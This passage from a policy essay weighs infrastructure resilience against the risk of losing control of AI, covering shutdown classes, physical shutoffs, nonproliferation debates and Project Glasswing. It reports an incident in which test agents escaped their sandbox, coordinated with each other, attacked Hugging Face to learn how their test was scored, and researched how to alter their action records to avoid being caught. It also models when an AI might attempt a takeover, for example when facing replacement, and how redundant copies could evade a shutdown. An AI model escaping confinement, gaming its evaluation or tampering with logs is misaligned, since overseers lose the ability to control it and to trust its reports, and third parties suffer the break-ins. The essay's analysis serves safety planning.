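| Water pumping | Staff who can work the valves by hand | The controllers, and mobile phones for calling staff in |
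| Card payments | Cash, or cards that work offline for small sums | The bank's data centre |

The last column matters because a backup designed with no regard for the cause of a failure may fail along with the original. When Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, Bellevue Hospital had generators on its thirteenth floor, above the flood, but the water disabled their fuel pumps in the basement. Staff and soldiers carried fuel up the stairs until the hospital moved its patients elsewhere. Planners still have to consider floods, thieves and faulty updates, but they do so to test the backup, not to decide whether to have one.

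This approach also makes it easier for people with different fears to agree. Suppose a hospital estimates the yearly chance of losing its records system for several days as 2 per cent from storms and power cuts, 3 per cent from faulty updates and 1 per cent from criminals. One trustee thinks an AI system outside anyone's control adds another 1 per cent, and another thinks it adds nothing. If printed summaries and trained staff would prevent $50 million of harm each time, they are worth $3.5 million a year to the first trustee and $3 million to the second. Both trustees would therefore vote for these measures if they cost $2 million a year.

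The two trustees would vote differently on a measure that works only against a loss of control. If it prevented the same harm and cost $300,000 a year, the first trustee would value it at $500,000 and the second at nothing. The more causes a measure covers, the less its value depends on the disputed one.

The two trustees in the same example may still disagree. The calculation assumes that the summaries work equally well whatever the cause of the outage, but a deliberate attacker, human or AI, may try to disable the backup first, unlike a storm. The trustees may also disagree about how long an outage could last. Three days of printed records would satisfy someone worried about a faulty update, while someone who expects several regions to fail at once might want enough paper, fuel and staff for a month. They could still agree to buy the first three days' worth and disagree only about the rest.

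## Whether resilient infrastructure helps if control of an AI system is lost

An AI system outside anyone's control might try to disable the backups that hospitals and utilities rely on. Krueger's claim that resilience is meaningless if humanity goes extinct assumes that resilience does little to prevent extinction. Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that resilience can do a great deal to prevent it, even against a hostile AI system.

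### Costly recovery and impossible recovery

The 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control covers cases where regaining control is extremely costly and cases where it is impossible. Gruetzemacher, a researcher at Wichita State University, treats the two separately and argues that governments need a plan for stopping the system and recovering afterwards if regaining control is extremely costly. If it is impossible, no such plan can help, and only work done in advance is useful. People might survive in that case, but they would have little say over their future. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to change conditions beforehand so that incidents that would have been impossible to reverse are only extremely costly to reverse.

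He also separates accidents from hostile acts. In an accident, AI systems might compete for electricity or money faster than people can supervise them, and breaking the connection between them ends the problem. For this he proposes automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. A hostile system would work against attempts to stop it, so he proposes deliberate steps of increasing severity, each of which stays in place until someone has verified that the danger is over. The severity of the response has three classes:

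| Class | Response | Likely harm from the response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Isolate or switch off AI systems, in one data centre at most | Little disruption to essential services |
| 1 | Shut down groups of data centres, cut network connections, disable robots | Severe damage to supply chains if it lasts for days |
| 2 | Shut down power and production over wide areas | Loss of food, water and medical care, possibly for billions of people |

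After an AI system is stopped, copies of it might lie dormant on home computers and start again when the network returns, so Gruetzemacher wants authorities to remove the threat before they restore services. Searching for copies could take much longer than the shutdown, and people would have to manage without the services until the search ended.

### Leaving fewer systems open to takeover

Resilience can help before an incident by putting essential systems out of an AI's reach. In one of Gruetzemacher's examples, robots would stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic code from human-controlled equipment. Hardware would enforce this so that software could not override it. In another example, every large power station and grid would have a physical shutdown control that nobody could bypass by hacking, and restarting would require two people.

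These measures rely on physical and mathematical limits that greater intelligence does not remove, so they do not require anyone to outwit a superintelligent system. For example, a program cannot turn a switch that has no connection to a computer. The AI system would have to persuade a person to turn it, which is less certain to work and more likely to be noticed.

Suppose that an AI system could take over any of 100 power stations through a software flaw, and that new controls mean it must also persuade two employees at each station. If it has a 20 per cent chance of persuading each employee, its chance of taking over any one station is 4 per cent. It would gain about four stations on average, too few to control the grid, but its chance of gaining at least one is 1 − 0.96<sup>100</sup>, or about 98 per cent. The controls would therefore protect much better against a takeover of the whole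 grid than against an attack that needs only one station. The calculation assumes that each crew decides independently, but a convincing forged order from the energy ministry might fool many crews at once.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a reply to some of the RAND research that Gruetzemacher builds on, points out that such measures, if they worked, would protect against escaped AI systems and also against a hostile state, or a single company that used an obedient superintelligence to seize power. Even freely available models would then no longer pose an existential risk.

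It is very uncertain whether that condition would hold. Gruetzemacher says that experts would have to list every condition that keeps recovery possible, and he does not know which organisation could manage the work. His examples assume that systems now considered secure would remain secure against a superintelligence. Many of the measures would also have limited effect unless countries around the world adopted them.

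### Random faults and deliberate attacks

If a water company halves the share of failures that its two controllers have in common, it nearly halves its accidental downtime. It should not expect the same improvement against an intelligent attacker, because the attacker looks for the weakest point, while accidental faults occur at random.

Suppose a main system and its backup share 20 hidden weaknesses. Each weakness is equally likely to make both systems fail by accident, and an attacker who finds any one can disable both. The table shows what happens as the company removes weaknesses, when an attacker has a 5 or 50 per cent chance of finding each one.

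| Shared weaknesses left | Accidental failures, compared with the start | Weaker attacker succeeds | Stronger attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 64% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 40% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 75% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 50% |

Removing half the weaknesses halves the accidental failures. It also lowers the weaker attacker's chance of success by more than a third, but it makes almost no difference to the stronger attacker's chance. The company has to remove nearly every weakness to lower that chance much.

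Two independent controllers rarely fail at the same time by accident, but an attacker with access to both can switch them off together, and can choose to do it on the coldest night of the year.

Diversity still makes the attacker do more work, and each extra step is another chance for somebody to notice. A technical report by OpenAI on an attack by its own AI agents recommends overlapping, independent controls to prevent, detect and limit intrusions, so that attackers have to defeat all of them at once. It also warns that agents may find and exploit a single misconfiguration in an otherwise perfect system. The most dependable backups against such an attacker are those it cannot reach through a network, such as hand-operated valves and paper records, although it could still try to deceive the people who use them.

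### The Hugging Face incident

The attack that led to OpenAI's report took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks by themselves. Some of the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

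This incident was much less serious than loss of control in Gruetzemacher's sense. OpenAI stopped the tests and shut the models down, and no essential service failed. For infrastructure, the incident is mainly useful for checking whether ordinary security work addresses the weaknesses that AI agents exploit.

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face exploited many common weaknesses, such as login details that people had left exposed on the internet. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists mostly familiar remedies. The company closed the flaws that had let the intruders in, replaced the stolen credentials, tightened its controls and arranged for serious alerts to reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, reports that Joshua Wright found no new techniques in the attack and rated the agents well below the best human attackers.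 SANS adds that ordinary techniques keep succeeding because so many organisations have not finished basic security work.

The agents also exploited software flaws that nobody had known about, so no fix was available. Ordinary measures can still limit how far an intruder gets after exploiting such a flaw. OpenAI's report says that basics such as separating networks and giving each program as little access as possible "remain as vital as ever", but that organisations should never assume any one control is fully robust.

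However, security work alone would not have removed the cause. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), training had reinforced complex forms of cheating, and the agents rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. METR did not examine OpenAI's investigation or planned fixes, so the account of the security failures comes mainly from the two companies involved.

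A utility that replaced exposed passwords and separated its networks would probably be safer from agents like these. But that is weak evidence that the same measures would work against a far more capable system, which might find many more unknown flaws.

### Surviving a shutdown

If officials expect a shutdown of the power grid to kill many people, they may wait too long to order one. Gruetzemacher argues that preparing for the harm would make them more willing to order one. He suggests that the damage needed to justify a shutdown should roughly equal the damage the shutdown would do. Making shutdowns less harmful therefore lowers the threshold for ordering one.

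Suppose officials suspect that an uncontrolled AI system will kill 100 million people unless the government shuts down the grid. The shutdown would kill 10 million people in an unprepared country and 1 million in a prepared one. If the shutdown was certain to work, officials who wanted to minimise expected deaths would order it if they thought the probability of the threat being real was above 10 per cent in the unprepared country, or above 1 per cent in the prepared one. If the shutdown had only a 50 per cent chance of working, these thresholds would double.

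A lower threshold also means more mistaken shutdowns. Officials in the prepared country would shut down the grid if they saw a 5 per cent chance that the threat was real, and 19 times out of 20 they would kill a million people for nothing. Shutting down would still kill fewer people on average, since waiting would kill an expected 5 million. But few governments would stay in power after such a mistake, and officials might delay for that reason however well they had prepared.

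Gruetzemacher's priorities are food, medicines and power. He thinks food is the easiest place to start, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after disasters that destroy crops or block the sun. He says no state has acted on their findings, however. Medicine supplies depend on long chains of companies that use digital systems to place and track orders. For power, he recommends redundancy, and notes that cold countries would be especially vulnerable to losing natural gas in winter.

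The amounts would have to be much larger than for an ordinary emergency. The British government suggests that households keep three days of food, which would run out early in a shutdown lasting several weeks.

There is little evidence that making shutdowns less disruptive would lead officials to act sooner. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played the senior US officials who advise the president during a global cyberattack. About a week into the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Identifying who was behind the attack was a key need for shaping the international response. Officials with ample stockpiles might therefore still hesitate until they knew what was causing an attack. Gruetzemacher calls for extremely high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown, but leaves detection and verification out of his framework.

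### Political support for resilience

Gruetzemacher says that resilience is politically easier than slowing AI development, and that it can begin before researchers know how to align AI with human values. He is probably right that fewer people object to resilience. Food reserves and spare transformers are also useful in wars and storms, and Jackson recommends resilience to governments that want to win the AI race.

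Getting resilience funded is harder than getting people to approve of it. The US cyber defence agency, CISA, lost about a third of its staff while Congress was focused on cyberattacks, and governments' failure to act on the food research also counts against Gruetzemacher's claim. He accepts that preparing to shut down networks or power grids would be politically difficult, and considers only the automatic circuit breakers politically easy.

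Some pauses are also easier than his comparison suggests. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models intended for release, and still had its largest planned training run on hold in late August. A temporary pause by one company is far easier to arrange than the international ban Krueger wants, so the political advantage of resilience depends on which kind of pause it is compared with.

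### Whether resilience would deter an AI system

Gruetzemacher also claims that resilience would deter hostile AI systems, because a takeover would be harder to plan and they would have more reason to expect people to shut them down. He cites no experiment or case in which this has happened.

Deterrence works only if the system has something to lose. Suppose a system values continued operation at 60 points, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed attempt at zero. It would attempt a takeover only if it thought the chance of success was above 60 per cent. Resilience that cut the chance from 70 to 30 per cent would deter it. But if the developer was about to replace the system, waiting would be worth nothing to it, and even a 1 per cent chance would justify an attempt. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that systems may take significant risks if they know they will soon be replaced.

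The Hugging Face incident provides a little evidence, which is not encouraging. Many agents believed they would be disqualified from the test if they were caught cheating. METR found that instead of stopping, they extensively researched how to alter the records of their actions. Some agents refused to take part, but in the reasoning OpenAI published, they called the attack unethical and did not mention fear of punishment. Being disqualified from a test is very different from being shut down, so this evidence doesn't settle the matter. Researchers could test the claim more directly by giving agents a chance to break rules in a simulation and varying how likely someone is to stop them.

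Resilient infrastructure can be useful even if it does not deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. If it lowers the attempt's chance of success from 70 to 30 per cent, for example, the attempt is less dangerous.

### Redundancy that keeps a dangerous system running

AI systems run in data centres, which need power and network connections. Operators add backups for all three so that no single failure causes an outage. These backups would also make a dangerous AI system harder to stop.

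The internet is the clearest case in which resilience could make it harder to stop an AI system that threatens humanity. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a global internet shutdown as one of three extreme responses to an AI system that has spread around the world. *How to kill a rogue AI*, a Vox article about this work, explains that a shutdown isn't feasible because the internet has too many cables and built-in redundancies. The same redundancy makes it less likely that a war would cut the world off.

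As with any other backup, each extra copy of an AI system makes it more likely that at least one keeps running. Suppose that copies are running in ten data centres, and that authorities have a 95 per cent chance of shutting down each one within a day. The chance that at least one copy is still running after a day is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent. With copies in 50 data centres, it is about 92 per cent.

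Cutting off the electricity supply might hurt people before it stopped the AI system. A data centre with three days of generator fuel would outlast a hospital with two, and a data centre with its own gas turbines might run for much longer.

Not all redundancy has this effect, because some kinds are of little use to a computer:

| Measure | Helps people through a shutdown | Could keep an AI system running |
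|---|---|---|
| Stored food and medicines | Yes | No |
| Hand-operated water valves and printed records | Yes | No |
| Generators at hospitals | Yes | Hardly |
| Spare transformers and power lines | Yes, once power returns | Yes, if they also supply data centres |
| Extra network routes | Yes, if the network stays on | Yes |
| Additional data centres | Yes, if they run essential services | Yes |

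Someone worried mainly about loss of control would spend first on the measures in the top three rows, while a utility worried about storms and faulty updates would probably want more from the bottom three. They disagree about only part of the list, and they do so because data centres share their power and networks with everyone else.

### Separate shutoffs for data centres

Shutoffs for individual data centres would reduce the conflict. If staff could disconnect a data centre from the grid, its own generators and the network, a government could stop the AI systems there without cutting power to the surrounding town. Spare transformers would then be much less of a problem, because making the town's supply more reliable would not keep the data centre running. In Gruetzemacher's terms, a Class 1 response might be enough where authorities would otherwise need Class 2.

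The shutoffs would have to be physical and operated by people, since a capable AI system might disable a control that relied on software. Gruetzemacher also wants circuit breakers to disconnect by default if someone tampers with them. The consultancy Gartner recommends a similar safeguard for AI that helps to run infrastructure, a secure override that only authorised operators can use. Gartner is concerned about badly configured AI rather than a hostile system, according to ICTbusiness' *AI Will Shut Down National Critical Infrastructure in a G20 Country*, but the same device could guard against both.

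Disconnecting by default, however, can shut down data centres by mistake. If 1,000 data centres had shutoffs and each tripped by mistake once every ten years, there would be about 100 unnecessary shutdowns a year. Many hospitals, banks and utilities depend on the same data centres, so each mistake could interrupt essential services. Operators could limit the damage by keeping the computers that run those services in separate buildings, or at least on separate circuits, from those that run advanced AI. That would be expensive, and it would be especially difficult where the essential services themselves use advanced AI.

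An attacker could also use the shutoffs as a weapon. A single remote control for every data centre in a country would work quickly, but anyone who gained access to it could disable them all at once. Local switches that need two people are much harder to misuse, but take longer to operate. Neither arrangement would stop copies of the AI system running on home computers or in countries without shutoffs.

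A shutoff also depends on someone deciding to use it. On 27 June 2026, almost two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in the same kind of test. Staff investigated and advised that there was no need to stop it. For its most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A company can apply that rule to its own tests with fairly little disruption, but a government could apply it to a data centre that serves hospitals only if the hospitals could manage without the data centre.

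## Where the measures conflict

Shutoffs deal with AI systems that are already running, but governments also have to decide who may build and use the most capable systems. Those decisions can reduce existential risk while weakening infrastructure, or do the opposite.

### Policing dangerous inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are useful, and grey ones, which also do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists could not have kept the method secret for long, and no government could have collected all the materials.

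Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, and countries have no dependable way to solve global problems together. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom considers the truth of the hypothesis an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

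He considers mild remedies before drastic ones. Governments could screen laboratory staff, restrict materials, or slow dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, but he thinks each would give only partial protection. For example, halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce the risk from an easily made weapon by only 5 or 10 per cent, because one such person may be enough to cause the catastrophe.

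Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" argues that general protection against catastrophic technologies would require preventive policing, in which states watch people closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. It would also require global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. In Bostrom's most extreme illustration, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI programs alert officers to suspicious behaviour.

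The policing would have to be almost perfect. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, whatever the punishment. In a world of eight billion people, that is at least 8,000 people. Even if the police stopped 99 per cent of them, the rest could still destroy 80 cities. Bostrom says almost nothing about the dangers of the surveillance this policing would require, because he considers them well known. He does not claim that his argument settles whether to build it.

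### Failures that nobody intends

Preventive policing would not have stopped the CrowdStrike outage, because nobody meant to cause it. Manheim concludes that neither policing nor making people's motives more alike reduces fragility. He wants research funders to consider how each technology might fail and what else would fail with it, and to invest explicitly in technologies that promote resilience.

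Manheim pictures civilisation as a robot exploring a landscape in search of rewards. Bostrom worries about hidden traps, and people can respond by keeping the robot away from the areas most likely to contain them. Manheim worries that the robot will dig so much in apparently safe ground that the ground collapses, and keeping it away from the traps would not prevent this.

He still considers the two hypotheses compatible, since a world can contain both dangerous technologies and fragile systems. He also accepts that restricting technology and governing it globally could greatly reduce fragility. For example, an international body could require spare capacity that no company would pay for on its own. Bostrom supports protective technology and thinks that a period of vulnerability ends once people can stop the damage at a reasonable cost. So they disagree much less about global governance and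 protective technology than about policing.

Preventive policing could even increase fragility. A worldwide surveillance system would itself be critical infrastructure, and a faulty update could disable it everywhere at once. If governments had relied on it and neglected other defences, they would then have little protection.

### Nonproliferation and single points of failure

Nonproliferation applies similar reasoning to AI by limiting who can obtain powerful models. Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor oppose such limits in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, and worry more about what people will do with it than about superintelligence. They accept that nonproliferation would be appealing as a defense against superintelligence, because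 governments could watch a handful of developers.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments could enforce limits on who can build capable AI models. Many organisations already know how to build them, training keeps getting cheaper, and criminals can ignore licensing requirements.

Critics also think that restricting AI to a few companies would reduce resilience. More hospitals, banks and utilities would rely on the same model, and anyone who found a flaw in it could attack all of them. The theft of one model could end the restrictions' protection overnight, after governments had spent years on them instead of on defences for the likely targets. Only those companies' own researchers would have the deep access that safety research needs.

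These objections can both be true of a badly enforced policy, which could fail to keep powerful models from spreading and still concentrate the legal supply in a few hands. A law-abiding utility might have two suppliers to choose from, while criminals used a stolen or foreign model.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people with very different views of AI could agree on most resilience measures, such as protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government, setting up early-warning systems and protecting whistleblowers. They expect disagreement about open release of models, more competition between developers, wide access to AI for defence, and having several regulators instead of one. They admit that these four measures could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but still cautiously recommend them and want governments to be ready to change course.

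### When delay helps

There may be no good defence against some capabilities once they are widespread. A software company can release a fix in days, but a vaccine against a new disease takes months to develop and distribute. Bostrom suggests that no protective technology may be possible against nuclear weapons. For dangers like these, limiting access may be the best protection, even if temporary. Bostrom argues that a short delay can be worthwhile even if people eventually develop every dangerous technology, because a defence may be developed in the meantime.

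Kapoor and Narayanan reply in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that restrictions on AI achieve a delay of a few months at most. Anyone can download and run open-weight models, which are only months behind the best closed ones. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least partly enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, and AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. To get a longer delay, governments would have to license models, forbid open release and perhaps control what researchers publish.

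Kapoor and Narayanan would rather act on the later steps of a biological attack. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so screening orders for synthetic DNA helps whether or not AI supplied the plan. They are still open to some delay, and think that testing models before release could, if done well, give defenders more time to prepare.

Kapoor and Narayanan also point out that defenders have sometimes coped with new kinds of attack without restricting tools. Programs that find software flaws automatically have outperformed people for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. But the early internet went through a rough period when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites, and Kapoor and Narayanan do not expect the change to AI to be smooth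 either.

How much it helps to delay a capability's spread by a few months depends on how long the defence takes to build. For example, a capability might spread six months after the first company develops it. If operators start work on a 12-month defence as soon as the capability is developed, they are exposed for six months. A restriction that delays the spread by four months reduces that to two. If the defence means replacing old controllers, which takes five years, the same restriction reduces the exposure only from 54 months to 50. If no defence is possible, the restriction only postpones the danger.

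Restrictions are also easier politically, because a president can impose them on a few companies by order, whereas resilience requires legislators to provide money and many agencies to work together. Kapoor and Narayanan think the US government is bad at this, which they see as one reason restrictions look attractive. The cuts at CISA support their view, but also count against relying on resilience alone, because unfunded defences will not be ready when a capability spreads.

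### Adaptation buffers

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) treats limits on AI and resilience as complements. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. It divides the route to harm into five steps: somebody develops a capability, the capability spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use does initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Limits on AI act on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three.

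For an attack on critical infrastructure, Bernardi and colleagues suggest measures at each of the last three steps. Avoidance makes the attack less likely, for example through international agreements to prosecute attackers. Defence makes it less likely to succeed, through better security and shared warnings. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, through redundancy, rapid repair plans and compensation.

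*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares this to road safety. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing. Seatbelts, airbags, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving reduced deaths without restricting cars to a few trusted drivers. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because society had decades to adapt to cars, and one bad driver cannot crash every car at once.

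In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, proposed using the time before a new AI capability spreads to prepare defences, rather than trying to stop the capability from ever spreading. One company usually reaches a new capability first, at great expense, and others follow as the cost falls. Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer.

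Figures from Bernardi and colleagues help show how long a buffer might last. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth as much. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a group with $10 million could afford a capability that had cost $1 billion four years earlier. Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate of a few months is much shorter because once a developer publishes an open-weight model, others don't have to pay to train it.

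Companies and governments can therefore lengthen the buffer by guarding models against theft and delaying open release. A temporary limit on access can be part of a resilience plan in this way, but it achieves little unless operators use the extra time to prepare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current resilience efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

### Agreement between two camps

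In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, and another group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates rapidly once AI systems automate AI research. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views. Even so, they joined three members of the other group, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published that November. Nicholas Carlini, an AI security researcher, brought them together and wrote the first draft.

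The joint article lists eleven points of agreement, several of which are forecasts. For example, both sides expect AI to be at least as important as the internet. They also agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, the world would not be normal at all.

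Most of the other points of agreement are about policy. Both sides say that researchers have not solved how to make AI systems behave as people intend, and that people should treat every system as possibly misaligned. They agree that current AI systems should not have autonomous control over critical systems. They want developers to be open about their safety measures and accept independent audits, governments to build their own expertise, and AI to spread through the economy, partly so that defenders can use it. Both also think a rapid, secret advance in AI would be dangerous.

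The two sides still disagree about how soon strong AGI might arrive. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody will build it in a laboratory, because it would need long experience of the real world. They also think other controls can manage AI even if researchers never fully solve alignment. The *AI 2027* side expects those controls to fail against systems much more capable than people. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written by members of that side, also rejects the idea that governments can set some risks aside as speculative.

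The eleven points do not cover export controls, licences for developers or bans on open-weight models. The two sides agreed mostly on measures that serve both aims, and left out nonproliferation, the measure that divides them most. A government could still adopt most of the list without first deciding who is right about superintelligence.

### Restricted release in 2026

Anthropic tried to create an adaptation buffer when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026. Its programme, Project Glasswing, gave the model to organisations that could use it to find and repair flaws in important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and Cisco, and more than 40 other organisations got access, according to Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world’s software, and Anthropic’s mythology*. Anthropic offered up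 to $100 million in usage credits. Hindustan Times compared the announcement to one in 2019, when OpenAI called its model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, then released it within months.

In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations to its Claude Mythos preview. They came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and telecoms companies and health care providers (Engadget, *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*). In August, Anthropic made the newer Mythos 5 available in Claude Security, a product that scans companies' code, and announced a $35 million fund for open-source software security (SecurityWeek, *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders*).

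OpenAI made a similar choice with GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI plans to widen access and relax its cyber safeguards for defenders through a programme called Daybreak. Anthropic's programme is easier to assess because the company publishes counts of flaws found and repaired.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the partners' software. Mozilla repaired 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Companies can repair flaws quickly when the code is their own. Customers of Claude Security, using a less capable model, repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

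Open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, was a harder case. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck checked Anthropic's records about five months after the launch. The table combines his figures with Anthropic's own and with those from Anthropic's public dashboard that the computer security project Openwall (2026) quoted in May.

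| Open-source flaws | 22 May | About five months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by the model | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,550 |
| Repaired, on Anthropic's dashboard | 97 | 421 |
| Repaired, in Anthropic's detailed ledger | – | 202 |

According to the dashboard's figures, maintainers repaired about 22 flaws a week over the summer. Roughly 1,900 reported flaws were still waiting for repair, excluding about 245 reports that Anthropic withdrew. Repairing them at that rate would take more than a year and a half, several times the few months that Kapoor and Narayanan think a restriction can provide. The true backlog may be smaller, because maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it.

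The counts also probably overstate the danger. Garrity found that, among flaws both had rated, the model rated 91.5 per cent as serious and maintainers 51.3 per cent. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received five reports and confirmed one security flaw. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. VulnCheck has a commercial interest because it sells information about software flaws, but its figures come from Anthropic's own records.

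Anthropic reached open-source maintainers, but often sent them more reports than they could handle. Some asked the company to slow down, and a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average. Anthropic has since supported a project that helps maintainers sort reports, and the August fund may help more. Paying maintainers for their time would probably improve security more than a better model for finding flaws would.

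Small utilities had less direct help. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people, far more than an attack on a town's water company could. New partners also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which would be difficult for a company with one or two IT staff. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promised to give priority to more providers of essential infrastructure, but that description fits a large national grid operator as well as a small utility.

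A small utility still benefits when someone repairs software it uses. One of the repaired flaws was in wolfSSL, a security component in billions of devices. But the utility has to install the update, and its industrial controllers may be years behind on updates. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing important but insufficient, and want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies.

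This case offers support to both sides. An immediate public release would have given attackers a powerful tool for finding thousands of unrepaired flaws. But restricting the release could not increase the number of people available to repair them, and that shortage limited how much safer the software became. The restriction also left one company with an unpublished list of more than 20,000 suspected flaws, which would be very valuable to a thief and is the sort of single point of failure that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about.

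### Defending with AI without depending on it

The joint article supports defenders' use of AI but opposes AI control of critical systems, and these aims can conflict during an attack. An AI program watching a water company's network might detect an intruder within seconds and be able to stop the attack by disconnecting the pump controllers. Waiting for an engineer to wake up and approve this may give the intruder time to finish, but letting the program act alone would give it control of a critical system.

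An infrastructure operator can avoid much of this conflict by using AI to make improvements that last without it. When AI finds a flaw in a controller's software and engineers repair it, the controller stays safer even if the AI company closes. An AI program that monitors the network protects it only while the program is running. If staff stop learning to spot intruders themselves, the operator will be worse off when the program fails than if it had never bought one.

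Where constant monitoring is worthwhile, the company can restrict what the program does without approval. It might let the program block one laptop for ten minutes, which is easy to reverse, but have an engineer approve any command to a pump. The company would then fail to stop some of the fastest attacks, and would need hand-operated valves for those cases. It could hardly justify giving the program more autonomy while any AI system might be misaligned, a possibility both sides of the joint article accept.

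Narayanan and Kapoor object to developers giving AI systems more data and authority so that the systems can make better safety decisions. They argue that this builds up the power feared by people who worry about superintelligence. A utility that let an AI program run its pumps to keep other AI systems out would have the same problem.

### Many suppliers or a few

If hundreds of utilities used the same monitoring program, one faulty update could disconnect pumps across a country. Using several suppliers would reduce that danger, but a regulator can inspect a few companies more closely than many. Bostrom, for example, would have a small number of closely monitored companies make synthetic DNA, so that laboratories do not buy their own machines.

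Manheim notes that programmers make a similar choice when they replace several pieces of code that do the same job with a single piece. This makes the software easier to maintain, but a mistake in the shared piece affects everything that uses it. He contrasts this with ecosystems, where many species have overlapping roles and one can partly replace another.

Suppose a regulator has 20 inspectors to oversee the companies that supply AI to 1,000 utilities. With two suppliers, the regulator can assign ten inspectors to each, and each supplier has a 1 per cent chance a year of a failure that disables its customers. With ten suppliers, each gets two inspectors, and each supplier's annual chance of such a failure rises to 3 per cent.

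An average of 10 utilities would then fail each year with two suppliers, and 30 with ten. But with two suppliers, there is about a 2 per cent chance each year that at least half the utilities fail together. With ten, at least five suppliers would have to fail for that to happen, and the chance of this is less than one in 100,000 if their failures are independent. The failures would not be fully independent, because models from different companies make similar mistakes, so the real benefit of having more suppliers would be smaller.

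The result is reversed for loss of control. If the same percentages were each developer's chance of losing control of an advanced system, the chance of at least one loss of control would be about 2 per cent with two developers and 26 per cent with ten. A utility benefits from an extra supplier because it may need only one working system, but an extra developer adds to the risk of extinction because a single failure may be enough to cause it.

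A government could reduce this conflict by closely supervising the few companies that train the most capable models, while encouraging many suppliers of smaller models that are good enough for infrastructure. This works less well if defenders need the most capable models to keep up with attackers, and Mozilla's experience with Mythos suggests that they sometimes do. Those defenders could get temporary access to these models for specific repairs, as in Project Glasswing, without building them into their daily operations.

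### The measures compared

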